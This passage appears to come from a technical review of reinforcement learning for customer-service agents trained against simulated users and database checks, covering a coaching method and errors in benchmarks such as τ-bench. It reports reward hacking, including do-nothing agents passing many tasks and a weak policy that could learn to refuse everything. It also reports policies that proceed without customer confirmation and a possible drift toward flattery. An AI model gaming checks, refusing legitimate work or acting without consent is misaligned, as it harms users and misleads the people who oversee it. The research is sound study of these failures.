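Phan and colleagues keep the task reward and add written coaching based on the messages and private thoughts of their simulated user, MIMESIS. MIMESIS learned to write these thoughts partly from conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's replies.

Suppose the policy offers three long itineraries, and the user's private thought is that none of them mentions the price. The coach might write that the policy should ask about the budget first. Each word in the policy's original reply then gets a weight that depends on how the note changes its probability:

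weight = σ(β × log(probability with the note / probability without it))

If β is 1, a word that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.67, an unaffected word gets 0.5, and a word that becomes half as probable gets 0.33. Training reinforces each word in proportion to its weight, alongside the usual GRPO update. Even words that the note makes less probable get some reinforcement, so only the task reward can penalize a bad reply. After training, the policy works without notes.

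In a setup with eight environments that followed Qian and colleagues, coaching raised the average score with the nine unfamiliar simulated users from 29.54 to 31.09. The score rose with every user, from a gain of 0.21 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2.57 points with Claude Opus 5. The coached and uncoached policies both trained with MIMESIS, so the improvement came from the coaching. The comparison doesn't show whether the private thoughts mattered, since a coach that read only the conversation might have given equally good advice.

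In this design, the policy receives the user's opinion as advice instead of a score. This weakens the incentive to please the user, but an easily flattered simulated user could still lead the coach to recommend flattery. The task reward would correct this only if the flattery made the task fail.

### What the checks leave out

A database check does not reward honesty about failure. In the earlier booking example, a false claim of success and an admitted failure both scored 0, as they do in the conversation with Davis.

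Bao and colleagues also observed the confirmation problem that Yao and colleagues had anticipated. When the simulated customer's "yes" was hidden, the untrained 4-billion-parameter policy went ahead without it in 18% of cases. After training with complete replies and a reward based only on the final database, it went ahead in 78%. The customer had usually agreed during training, so proceeding led to the correct database and asking again earned no extra reward. If a real customer's reply were lost, the trained policy might make a change the customer had refused.

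The same reward does not account for how much work the user has to do. A policy trained with 40% of the user's sentences hidden got users to say more, perhaps because repetition made up for the missing sentences. Even with nothing hidden, its conversations averaged 28.7 user sentences, compared with 19.1 for the policy trained with complete replies. Users did not take more turns, so a penalty for each extra turn, like UserRL's, would not have discouraged this.

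These checks also don't measure tone, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* showed with human users. A developer could add a separate reward for tone, but that would again require someone's opinion.

Many goals have no reference answer. If the goal is to help a grieving person, for example, many different replies might work, and there is no correct final state for a program to check against. PersuadeGym shows that a set of environments with ground-truth checks can easily end up relying on what the simulated user says when it includes a goal of this kind.

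### Errors in the checks themselves

Stored answers can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four families of tests for tool-using agents, including τ²-Bench's retail tasks. The experts disagreed with the official result in 92 runs (18.5%), which included both correct runs marked as failures and incorrect runs marked as passes. This rate combines all four families, two of which use language models as judges, so it is not an error rate for database checks alone. While building *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer set of customer-service tasks with emotional users, researchers reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and corrected 101.

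A policy can exploit some of these errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In many airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged, and the check requires no particular text. An agent that prints all the data it can find does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%, because its output sometimes includes the required text. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' original tests. A weak policy trained on these tasks could therefore raise its reward by learning to refuse everything.

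Other errors come from unclear rules. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks have more than one defensible answer. One rule allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents usually took this to mean that a customer who kept the booking should get nothing, but the stored answer includes the compensation. Three models made four attempts each at two such tasks, and only one of the 24 passed.

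The three models passed 37% of attempts on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest of the three on the unaffected tasks, had the largest gap (32.1% against 64.5%), which suggests that the low scores are due more to the unclear rules than to the tasks' difficulty. Cao also found two unclear rules in the retail tasks, but they affected no scores because the shop's tools blocked the disputed actions.

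A task that every rollout fails does no direct harm, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. But when only some rollouts pass, the policy learns whichever reading of the rule the annotator chose, and these readings may conflict between tasks. A later version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. Two of them depend on whether a customer with a basic economy ticket, which cannot be changed, may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. The revised answers allow this in one task and forbid it in the other, so a policy trained on both would earn reward for reading the same rules in opposite ways. Cao argues that adding one clarifying sentence to the airline's rules would have settled both tasks and any later ones that raise the same question.
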